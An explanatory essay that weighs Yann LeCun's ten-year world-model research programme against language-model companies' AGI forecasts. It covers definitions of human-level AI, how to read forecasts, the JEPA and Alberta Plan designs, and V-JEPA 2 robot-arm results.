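# AGI Timelines: Is a Ten-Year Horizon for World-Model Research Realistic, and Will Existing Systems Get There First?

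## What is being forecast, and what would count as being overtaken?

Researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems can be developed into machines with human-level intelligence, or whether that will take a kind of system nobody has built yet. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a new kind is needed and allows up to a decade for building it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to reach human-level intelligence much sooner by improving their existing products.

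The target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most tasks. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted "Nobel-level" research by AI in several fields within two years at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. LeCun told another audience that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, but thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed first. The three men were not all describing the same target, so their forecasts cannot be compared directly.

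### Language models, agents and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, adjusting the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely next time. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, published by the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức, gives LeCun's figure of about 20 trillion tokens of training text for a typical model. Next, developers usually train the model on example conversations, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code that has to pass a test. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, successful attempts earn a reward, and the training makes similar attempts more likely.

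To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program, often called a harness. The model writes a command, such as one to run a file or open a page. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed throughout. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, lists this among the gaps Hassabis wants to close, because people carry what they learn into the next situation while current models do not automatically update their underlying knowledge.

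The harness can greatly affect a system's score. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

A world model, by contrast, takes a situation and an action and predicts the situation that follows. For example, a slow sideways push near the base of a plastic bottle slides it along the table, while a push near the cap tips it over. The change happens at a height of w/(2μ), where w is the width of the base and μ is the coefficient of friction between bottle and table. How full the bottle is doesn't matter. With a base 7 cm wide and a coefficient of 0.4, any push above 8.75 cm tips the bottle. If the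 table is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, that height doubles to 17.5 cm, so a push between the two heights now slides the bottle instead of tipping it. Small children don't know the formula, but they have pushed enough things around to expect roughly the right result.

A machine with a model like that can plan by simulating a dozen pushes and choosing the one that would leave the bottle nearest to the goal. LeCun thinks agents need this ability and that current systems lack it. The design he favours, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

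An LLM will also answer the bottle question if somebody types it in. That is enough for Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who hold in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that a system has a world model if it can say what would happen under different circumstances. LeCun asks for more. In a talk that Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he wanted systems to learn models from sensory input and manipulate those models to plan. So the statement "LLMs have no world model" can be false in Chen's sense and true in LeCun's.

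### Three standards for human-level AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. For the argument between LeCun and the language-model companies, three standards capture most of the difference: remote work, all occupations, and learning.

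A system meets the remote-work standard when it can do almost everything a person could do for pay through a computer and an internet connection. The strictest standard Sarma and colleagues describe, which comes from forecasting work by Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, requires AI to equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" but doesn't specify what "most" covers. Hassabis requires every cognitive capability people have, including the creativity of great scientists and artists, so his 50% estimate is for a system much harder to build than one that can run an accounts department.

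The all-occupations standard adds manual work such as plumbing and nursing, so it requires capable robots as well as capable software. Survey answers about this standard are very sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but they list the gap among framing effects too, and framing probably explains much of it.

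The learning standard measures how efficiently a system learns something new. François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as skill-acquisition efficiency, with allowance for the knowledge and experience a learner starts with. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a similar proposal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to aim for systems that can adapt to exceed people at any human task, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by the speed of learning rather than by a fixed list of skills, because they think such a list would never end.

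A system could meet the remote-work standard but fail the learning standard. Suppose a company trains a model for every office job, using several million practice tasks for each. The model might replace accountants, translators and programmers. But if the company then wanted it to drive a forklift, engineers would have to collect several million more examples, while a new employee would need only a short course. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's strict version narrows this gap a little because it counts learning new skills among the tasks, and an accountant who needed a year to absorb each change in tax law would do the job badly. But it sets no limit on the resources used for learning. A system could also learn quickly and still fail the remote-work standard, as a cat does when it learns its way around a new flat in an afternoon but can't do office work.

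Whether current systems learn slowly compared with people depends on whether a person's earlier experience counts as training. In November 2026 LeCun pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car makers have billions of hours of training data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, a comment NDTV printed in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun's own figures partly support this reply. By his estimate, as Kiến Thức reported it, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is about 100 terabytes, compared with roughly 60 for a language model's training text. Measured in bytes, then, children don't learn from less data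 than language models, but LeCun's point is that they learn from a different kind.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. The count starts at the first move of the game and excludes the model's training, so the result alone doesn't show that Astra learns quickly. ARC Prize's organisers also cautioned that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, as Live Science noted in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

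### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Chen and his colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They define it informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they look for breadth across domains and depth within them. Johnson, writing for the university, reports that they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that frontier models have passed everything below the top tier, and add that hardly any humans pass the top tier either.

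They answer the complaint about slow learning by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is a fair reply under the remote-work standard, but under the learning standard they are conceding the complaint.

Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, many of them philosophers, raised a number of objections. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* piece defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system is intelligent. Maudlin may be right about intelligence, but a forecast of what machines will be able to do does not depend on it. Story's objection does affect forecasts,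 because someone has to decide whether physical skill counts. The philosophy post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds the main fault in the question itself.

Company executives have been less careful. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, found that neither man had given a definition or a test. Then on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence was here, but he did not identify a model or offer specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

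LeCun answered Musk with his point about teenage drivers. The proof, if it holds, is less of a problem for his current view than one might think. At an event in Seoul in October, which ITHome covered in *“AI 教父”杨立昆*, he had granted that next-word prediction does well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and said the difficulty lies in the physical world.

He also rejects the term AGI. He and his co-authors argue that people are not general, because evolution fitted them for a narrow range of tasks, and that they feel general because they cannot see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but he is not good at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Hassabis and Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time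 and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough time or memory to do that.

The argument is interesting, but little in the timelines dispute depends on it, because LeCun himself talks about "human-level" intelligence, and that phrase can replace "AGI" wherever others use it. His group's complaint about OpenAI's definition matters more in practice. To test a system against most economically valuable work, evaluators would need a set of tasks that keeps growing. The group's own definition also has a gap. Outside the range of human abilities, it counts only tasks "that have utility", and the group concedes that it has not yet defined utility precisely.

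### Four outcomes, and a merger

Whether LeCun's ten-year timeline is realistic and whether existing systems will reach the same goal first are separate questions. The world-model programme, the research that treats learned world models as the missing foundation, could succeed within ten years and still be overtaken by existing systems. Existing systems could also stall while the programme makes no progress.

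| | The programme succeeds within ten years | The programme does not succeed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing systems reach the target first | The schedule was realistic, but the programme arrives late | Existing systems overtake the programme, whose central idea remains unproven |
| Existing systems stall short of the target | LeCun is right about both the obstacle and the schedule | Human-level AI is further away than either side expected |

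The two questions are linked. Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of a long stagnation in AI, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. A plateau specific to language models would support LeCun's case, but tighter credit would hurt the world-model laboratories too and would not show whether he was right about the technology.

Existing systems will have overtaken the programme on its own terms if they meet the learning standard first, in the physical world as well as on a screen. If they can do all remote work but don't meet that standard, LeCun can fairly say that the problem he cares about is still open. That vindication would be awkward, though, because much AI research is remote work, and such systems could take over a large part of what remained to be done, including work on world models.

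The two lines of research may also merge, a possibility the table doesn't cover. Hassabis leads the development of Gemini, one of the main language-model families, and still expects to need new breakthroughs. Researchers on LeCun's side joined V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video, to a language model so that the pair could answer questions about videos. Goldfeder and colleagues explicitly decline to back a single architecture. If the first human-level system is a language model with a learned world model inside it, both camps will claim credit. A reasonable test would be to remove the world model and check whether the rest still meets the standard. If it does, existing systems got there by themselves. If it doesn't, the world-model programme supplied something necessary, regardless of who released the system.

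### How to read a forecast

Forecasters usually give a median, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2035 and her 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2070, meaning she gives a 10% chance to a date before 2029 and another 10% to a date after 2070 or to never. The interval extends much further after the median than before it because delays have no upper limit. Her median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2035, so she would not be wrong in any strong sense if it arrived in 2031.

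Many forecasts carry a condition that readers tend to overlook. For example, if a panel gives a 70% chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2045 if AGI does arrive before 2100, its overall probability of AGI by 2045 is half of 70%, or 35%. The date by which the panel gives AGI even odds is therefore later than 2045. Forecasts may also assume that investment and scaling will continue. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely does, but not every forecaster states this assumption.

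Forecasters also need a way to decide when the event has occurred, or when the question "resolves". Prediction platforms need criteria that a stranger can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that writing such criteria narrows the definition of the event. A narrower definition is easier to meet, so this alone probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the language-model approach, and Miles Brundage tried to fix the test in advance. They proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Microsoft and OpenAI, whose contract ties certain rights to the arrival of AGI, agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel must verify any declaration that it has arrived. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, raised the question of how the panel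 would decide.

Forecasts may also date different stages of progress. A capability can exist inside one company long before customers use it widely, and even longer before it shows up in economic statistics. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though software spreads faster than electrification did. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Who overtook whom should be judged by when the capability first existed.

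The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast after the question resolves, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. Judging a forecaster's skill takes many resolved questions. Amodei's remark at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year carries no probability, but people can check it in January 2027. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence has no date, though a system that reached that level could refute it if both sides agreed that it was still a language model.

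## What do world-model researchers propose, and why do they expect it to take years?

LeCun proposed an alternative to language models in his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He wanted machines that learn more like animals and people do, and whose behaviour comes from built-in objectives rather than hard-wired programs or outside rewards. Wollowski's 2024 lecture summary of the same title opens with this point about objectives. Nobody had built such a machine, and the paper mostly describes a design and the reasons for it. Richard Sutton and two colleagues in Alberta published a rival plan, also in 2022, that included a schedule.

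### The six modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design with six modules. An example task for a robot is clearing a dinner table, which LeCun says any ten-year-old can learn in one attempt.

The perception module takes in camera images and other signals and estimates the current state of the world. It keeps what matters for the task, such as where the plates and glasses are, and ignores the pattern on the tablecloth.

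The world model predicts what will happen next and fills in what the sensors miss, for example that a mug seen from the side probably still has coffee in it. It must be able to represent several possible outcomes, because a stack of plates may or may not slide.

The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort, and the robot tries to keep that number low over time. Engineers write one part, the intrinsic cost, in advance, and training cannot change it. It covers things like damage to the robot, wasted energy and broken rules of behaviour. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so a glass near the edge of the table counts as bad before it falls.

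The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost. The short-term memory stores states with their costs, and the critic trains on these records. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task, so that the same robot can clear the table and then load the dishwasher.

All six modules would be differentiable, which means that software can calculate how a small change in any input would change the cost. The robot can then improve a plan by adjusting its actions in small steps that lower the cost. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a machine must act to find out its reward. With a known cost function and a learned world model, the robot can predict that dropping a glass would have a high cost without dropping one. This matters more in driving,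 where a failed trial can kill somebody, than in games, which a computer can play millions of times.

LeCun's design specifies some parts in much more detail than others. Meta AI acknowledged in 2022 that he had yet to define how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) repeated an earlier critic's complaint that the configurator is underspecified. It also called the short-term memory an unstructured buffer, with no policy for forgetting, no index by time and no way to consolidate experience. Suppose a household robot learns that a guest is allergic to nuts. It has to store that fact either in the world model's weights, where changing it later means retraining, or in the buffer, where it disappears as soon as the buffer is cleared. The paper grants that LeCun was designing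 a way of learning and not a memory system for working agents, but a household robot would need both.

### How a JEPA learns

Meta AI called the world model the most complex piece of the architecture, and the JEPA is LeCun's proposal for building it. Let xₜ be what the machine observes at time t, and aₜ the action it then takes. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts xₜ into a list of numbers sₜ, called an encoding. A second network, the predictor, estimates the next encoding from sₜ and aₜ. In its simplest form, training adjusts both networks to make this quantity small:

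L = ‖Pred(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual encodings of the next observation. R is a penalty that stops all the encodings from becoming identical, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty is necessary because the first term has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs zero for every input, the predictor can also output zero and have no prediction error. Suppose a useful encoder represents three positions of a bottle as 0, 2 and 4, and the predictor is typically off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. A collapsed encoder represents all three positions as 0, with an error of exactly zero, so it does better on the first term alone. Adding a penalty for any variance below 1 reverses this. The useful encodings have a variance of about 2.7 and incur no penalty, while the collapsed ones have no variance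 and incur a penalty of 1. With λ set to 1, the total loss is 0.01 for the useful encoder and 1 for the collapsed one.

VICReg, a method LeCun helped develop, includes a penalty of this kind on every component of the encoding. A second penalty applies to components that vary together, because otherwise the encoder could pass the variance test by copying one number into every slot. Older contrastive methods prevent collapse by showing the network mismatched pairs and training it to keep them apart, but the number of pairs they need grows very quickly with the size of the encoding. A more recent alternative trains one copy of the encoder to match another copy that changes more slowly. LeCun's Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), list its disadvantage as "we don't completely understand why it works".

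The full version of JEPA also has a latent variable z, an extra input to the predictor that represents whatever cannot be inferred from the present. At a junction, one value of z might correspond to the car ahead turning left and another to its turning right. Trying several values produces several predicted futures instead of a blend of them. During training, the software picks the z that best fits what actually happened, so the amount of information z can carry must be limited. Otherwise, z could contain the answer and the predictor would learn nothing.

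### Planning as a search for actions

A trained JEPA can plan without further training. The machine encodes the current view as s₀ and a picture of the desired result as s*. Starting from s₀, it runs the predictor once for each action in a candidate sequence, feeding each predicted encoding back in with the next action. It searches for the sequence whose final encoding is closest to s*.

The robot might, for example, need to move the bottle from the previous section 30 cm to the right. Its model predicts that a gentle push near the base will slide the bottle 18 cm, a firmer one will slide it 29 cm, and a push near the cap will knock it over. The first two would leave the bottle 12 cm and 1 cm from the goal. The third gets a large penalty from what LeCun calls a guardrail, a fixed term in the cost that rules out dangerous or forbidden results. So the robot gives the firmer push and looks again.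 If the table was wet and the bottle slid 40 cm, the robot plans a small push back. Engineers call this cycle of planning, taking one step and planning again model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns its model from data.

According to the slides, guardrails can make such a machine "safe by construction", but that depends heavily on what the encoder keeps. Training rewards the encoder for leaving out whatever is hard to predict, and a guardrail cannot penalise something the encoding has left out. For example, a rule about hot pans won't work if the encoding doesn't record whether a pan is hot.

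Searching also gets harder as plans get longer. With ten possible pushes at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. Gradient descent avoids checking them all, but it can settle on a mediocre plan. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models, and his usual example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. If the journey took twelve hours and he planned it in tenths of a second, the plan would have 432,000 steps. At a higher level it has about two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane. The predicted state "at the airport" then becomes the goal for the level below, which plans going down to the street and finding a taxi, and so on until the lowest level plans how to get up from the chair. Higher levels can look further ahead because they leave out more detail. For example, a higher level can fairly safely predict that a taxi will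 stop without predicting which one.

### LeCun's case against language models

*Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that predicting the next word was "kind of a hack" and that existing systems understand the world less well than a house cat. He has several arguments for this, some stronger than others.

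One argument is that language models' errors compound. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these risks are independent and the model can't recover from an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, this is about 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun concludes in his slides that language models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

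The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misreads a question will get many things wrong in that answer and few in the next. If one 1,000-token answer in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none, the average is still one error per 1,000 tokens, but 90% of the answers are flawless. Models can also correct their mistakes. If a model has even a 5% chance of correcting a mistake at each later token, the probability of being on track settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, however long the text becomes. An agent that runs its own code can correct mistakes that a failed test reveals. When nothing reveals the mistake, as in a long legal argument that no one checks until the end, the chance of recovery falls towards zero and LeCun's formula applies again.

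The formula also applies outside language, because a world model that feeds its own predictions back in as inputs accumulates errors too. The slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. The robot limits these errors by looking at the table after every push, which serves the same purpose as running the test.

LeCun also compares how much data language models and children take in. In the March 2024 slides, a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. That makes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the model, and the child would overtake the model after 300 hours. In the later version of the comparison, given in the previous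 section, the ratio is less than two, because language models now train on more text and LeCun has cut his estimate of what the eyes take in by a factor of ten. On the newer figures, the child needs more than 8,000 hours to catch up, about half of its waking life.

LeCun's argument can't rest on its central number if that number can shrink that much in about two years. Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information, since one moment of vision looks almost exactly like the next. LeCun could answer that this redundancy is useful, because a network that learns by predicting one part of its input from another needs the parts to be related. But people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still develop normal intelligence, presumably with the help of touch, movement and hearing. His point about the kind of data still stands, but the obvious reply is that developers can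 train the same sort of network on video as well.

LeCun answers that reply with his argument about pixels. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but video frames have far too many possible versions for this. Even a tiny greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, and no computer can list a probability for each. Dawid and LeCun add that a network trained to give one prediction for an image will average over the possibilities and produce a blur. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that cutting video into word-like pieces for a very large model "doesn't work that well", because so many of the details are not in the input.

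Listing probabilities is difficult for long texts too, and Dawid and LeCun say that a distribution over the next hundred words is infeasible. Language models avoid this problem by predicting one token at a time, each given the ones before it, which assigns a probability to every possible passage without listing any of them. Networks can generate images piece by piece in the same way. Diffusion models, which LeCun describes in the same conversation, start from noise and move it step by step towards something that looks like real data. They avoid blur because they produce one sharp possibility instead of an average. The remaining argument against generating whole frames is that it wastes capacity on details such as the leaves on trees, which a driver can ignore while anticipating other cars. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how large the waste is.

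LeCun has conceded more about search than about his other arguments. He argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token without comparing alternatives, whereas a chess program looks at many possible moves before choosing one. When he put this to Manyika, he noted that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. Manyika pointed out that this is a form of search, and LeCun agreed. But he thinks such systems are "no longer pure LLMs" and that their search is primitive because it takes place among strings of words rather than in an abstract representation.

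The first reservation makes LeCun's claim easier to defend but less relevant, because the companies he is arguing with don't sell pure language models. A fixed amount of computation per token is also less of a limit than it sounds, since a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers does at least a thousand times as much computation as one that writes ten. The second reservation is more interesting. People can work out how to carry a sofa up a staircase without trying out sentences, and for problems like that, searching through encodings may well take far less computation than searching through words. The advantage is harder to see for proofs and computer programs, where the answer is a string of symbols. LeCun's plans in 2024 included dialogue systems that would search among abstract representations and then use a language model to put the result into words.

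In the conversation with Manyika, he also complains about cost. Companies pay experts to write model answers, but the possible questions are endless, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail on an unfamiliar version of a simple problem. He concedes that programs and proofs are an exception, since a computer can check them, so a system can grade its own work. The scope of this exception matters because AI research consists largely of writing and running programs.

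### What remains to be solved

Dawid and LeCun name three main challenges on the path to human-like machines: learning world models that serve any task, reasoning in a form that neural networks can learn, and planning with a hierarchy of actions. The Harvard slides divide these into smaller problems, most of which are questions about how something could work at all.

The hierarchy is the largest gap. LeCun wants a machine planning a trip to Paris to discover for itself that "at the airport" is a useful intermediate state and "facing north" is not. People can easily define the levels of such a trip by hand. In March 2024, two years after Meta AI presented the idea, his group was working on hierarchical planning with toy problems. In 2026 he told Manyika that lower levels should learn detailed short-term prediction and higher levels long-term prediction, and that deciding which level to use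 for a given problem was "a different story".

Long-range prediction is hard even when each step is nearly right, because possibilities multiply. If a situation can go two ways at every step, twenty steps lead to about a million futures, and the planner must prepare for either the average of them or the worst. Planning also makes a model's mistakes more harmful, because the search looks for the actions with the best predicted outcome and so tends to find the places where the prediction is too optimistic. If the robot has never pushed a bottle at the cap and its model wrongly predicts a smooth slide of exactly 30 cm, the search will select that push. The slides call for ways to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain, which requires a model that can estimate how reliable its predictions are.

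Defining the cost function, which measures how far a state is from the goal, is another open problem. Engineers can measure the distance between a bottle and its target, but no one has a formula for how tidy a kitchen is. LeCun proposes learning such costs by watching what people do, on the assumption that people prefer the states they bring about. The machine is also meant to have a large, persistent memory, but the design includes only a short-term one.

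Researchers also want machines to learn from little data, which is much of the reason for building a world model. Babies learn in their first months that hidden objects still exist, and by about ten months they have some idea of gravity, mostly from watching. They also learn by experimenting. LeCun gives the example of eight-month-olds who systematically throw their toys off the highchair, and he would like machines to experiment too, by choosing actions whose results they can't yet predict. If this works, a machine that already understands how things move should learn a new task in a few attempts. But physical experiments take time and break things, so researchers can't simply speed them up as they could with chess programs.

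These problems depend on one another. A planner can't be much better than its world model, and a poor plan may result from a flaw in the model, the cost function or the search. This is a good reason to expect the work to take years, but it isn't enough to estimate how many. The slides don't estimate how long each problem will take, so LeCun's dates are best read as an experienced researcher's judgement.

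### LeCun's dates and what they refer to

LeCun has given timelines for several different things. In February 2022, Meta AI suggested that training world models could be the main challenge for AI "over the next decades", and added that success was not guaranteed. In his March 2024 slides, LeCun estimated that human-level AI would take "years to decades", with cat-level and dog-level AI coming first.

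In October 2024, he said human-level AI was "years if not a decade" away, according to TechCrunch. This is the statement closest to a ten-year forecast, and a decade from that date ends in 2034. About seven months earlier, the upper end of his estimate had been decades. Loose phrasing probably explains the change better than any discovery made in that time.

The three to five years he mentioned in January 2025, also reported by TechCrunch, refer to the arrival of a new paradigm for AI architectures, which would fall between 2028 and 2030. Researchers would by then have stopped building their systems around language models, but the new systems could still be less capable than a cat. Combined with the October statement, this leaves roughly four to six years to get from a new architecture to human-level intelligence, which is a short time to solve the problems listed above.

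At the CES trade show in the same month, LeCun and his interviewer concluded that AI agents would take 10 to 15 years to become ubiquitous, according to ETCentric's *CES*. That points to 2035 to 2040 for widespread use of the technology, rather than for when it first exists.

His 2026 statements are mostly about obstacles. He told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" must come before advanced machine intelligence, his name for the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans, but he gave no year for them. Elsewhere in the conversation he said that a published idea can take five, ten, twenty or thirty years to become an industry, as it had for deep learning. Measured from the 2022 paper, that range runs from 2027 to 2052. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he dismissed the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete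 BS". His new company, AMI Labs, had recently raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a financial interest in this view, much as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one.

### Sutton's Alberta Plan

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, shares LeCun's view that intelligent machines must plan with a learned model of the world. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) call their programme "a plan for the next 5–10 years", which puts its end between 2027 and 2032. The research in that period is meant to fill gaps in the understanding of intelligence. The plan's twelve steps lead to prototypes, and the paper doesn't predict human-level AI by then.

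Sutton and his colleagues differ from LeCun about how a machine should learn. In his slides, LeCun recommends replacing reinforcement learning with model-predictive control, except when a plan fails and the world model or the critic needs correcting. Sutton's group defines the agent's whole purpose by its reward signal. LeCun also expects a machine to learn largely by watching video before it acts, whereas the Alberta agent has no separate training period and learns and plans a little at every moment.

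The plan starts with something surprisingly basic. In step 1 a learner predicts a number y* from a list of input features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. After every example it corrects each weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

Here y is the learner's prediction, xᵢ is the value of feature i, rescaled to a standard range, and αᵢ is the step size, which determines how much the learner adjusts that feature's weight after an error. Usually an expert chooses one step size for all the weights. Sutton and colleagues want the learner to set a separate one for each feature, so that it adapts quickly to relevant features and hardly at all to irrelevant ones. Statisticians have used similar rules for decades, but according to the plan, nobody has definitively established how rescaling the features during learning affects the result. Sutton and colleagues deliberately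 study each difficulty in the simplest setting where it occurs, which is thorough but slow.

Steps 2 to 6 add the discovery of new features, prediction over time, and control. Step 7 adds planning, and step 8 produces the first complete prototype, which can look only one time step ahead. The Alberta Plan warns that this prototype may not be impressive. Step 10 addresses the problem LeCun calls hierarchical planning. The agent takes a feature it has found useful, such as being at a door, and makes reaching it a subtask. It learns how to get there, then learns to predict the result, and can then plan with "go to the door" as a single action. In step 11, the agent keeps checking which subtasks help and replaces the ones that don't. In step 12, it assists another agent, possibly a person.

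Two groups that disagree about rewards, training and much else both propose learned models and learned abstractions for planning further ahead. Their agreement is modest evidence that the problem is real, although Sutton and LeCun have worked in the same field for decades and read much of the same work. Sutton and colleagues also explain better than LeCun does why such research is hard to schedule. A complete system needs good components, but researchers can't know which ones until they have built such a system. Sutton and colleagues propose to work on both at once and accept that some of the effort will be wasted.

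They describe all research plans as "suspect and provisional" and expect the last steps in particular to change. Sutton sounded more confident in a talk that summer. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reported him saying that understanding intelligence "may soon be within reach". Less than a year later, the DeepMind office he and his two co-authors had founded in Alberta had closed. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he was planning a non-profit, OpenMind Research, to continue the work.

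## How far has world-model research come?

Since 2022, researchers have built working versions of one part of LeCun's design, the world model, and have connected some of them to simple planners. In JEPA systems, a network predicts encodings, and a robot uses the predictions to choose its actions. Generative models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and World Labs' Marble, produce the video or scene itself, which a person can watch or move around in.

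The generative line is much larger than the JEPA line. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 163 papers that implement world models. Of these, 100 use diffusion or generate the future piece by piece, as a language model does, and only five use JEPAs. The survey concentrates on generative models and leaves out work in which the network never takes an action as input, so it undercounts JEPAs, though probably not by enough to change which line is larger.

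### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

The best-documented test of LeCun's idea on real machines is V-JEPA 2, which he helped develop at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages. They first hid parts of more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the encodings of the hidden parts, without labels for what anyone in the videos was trying to do. They then froze the encoder and trained a much smaller network to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm makes a given movement. This stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, cut into four-second clips.

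The team tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The robot received a picture of the desired outcome. At each step, the planner evaluated 800 possible actions and refined the most promising ones over ten rounds. The robot then carried out the best action and observed the scene again before the next step. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm. For comparison, the team also tested Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations.

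| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
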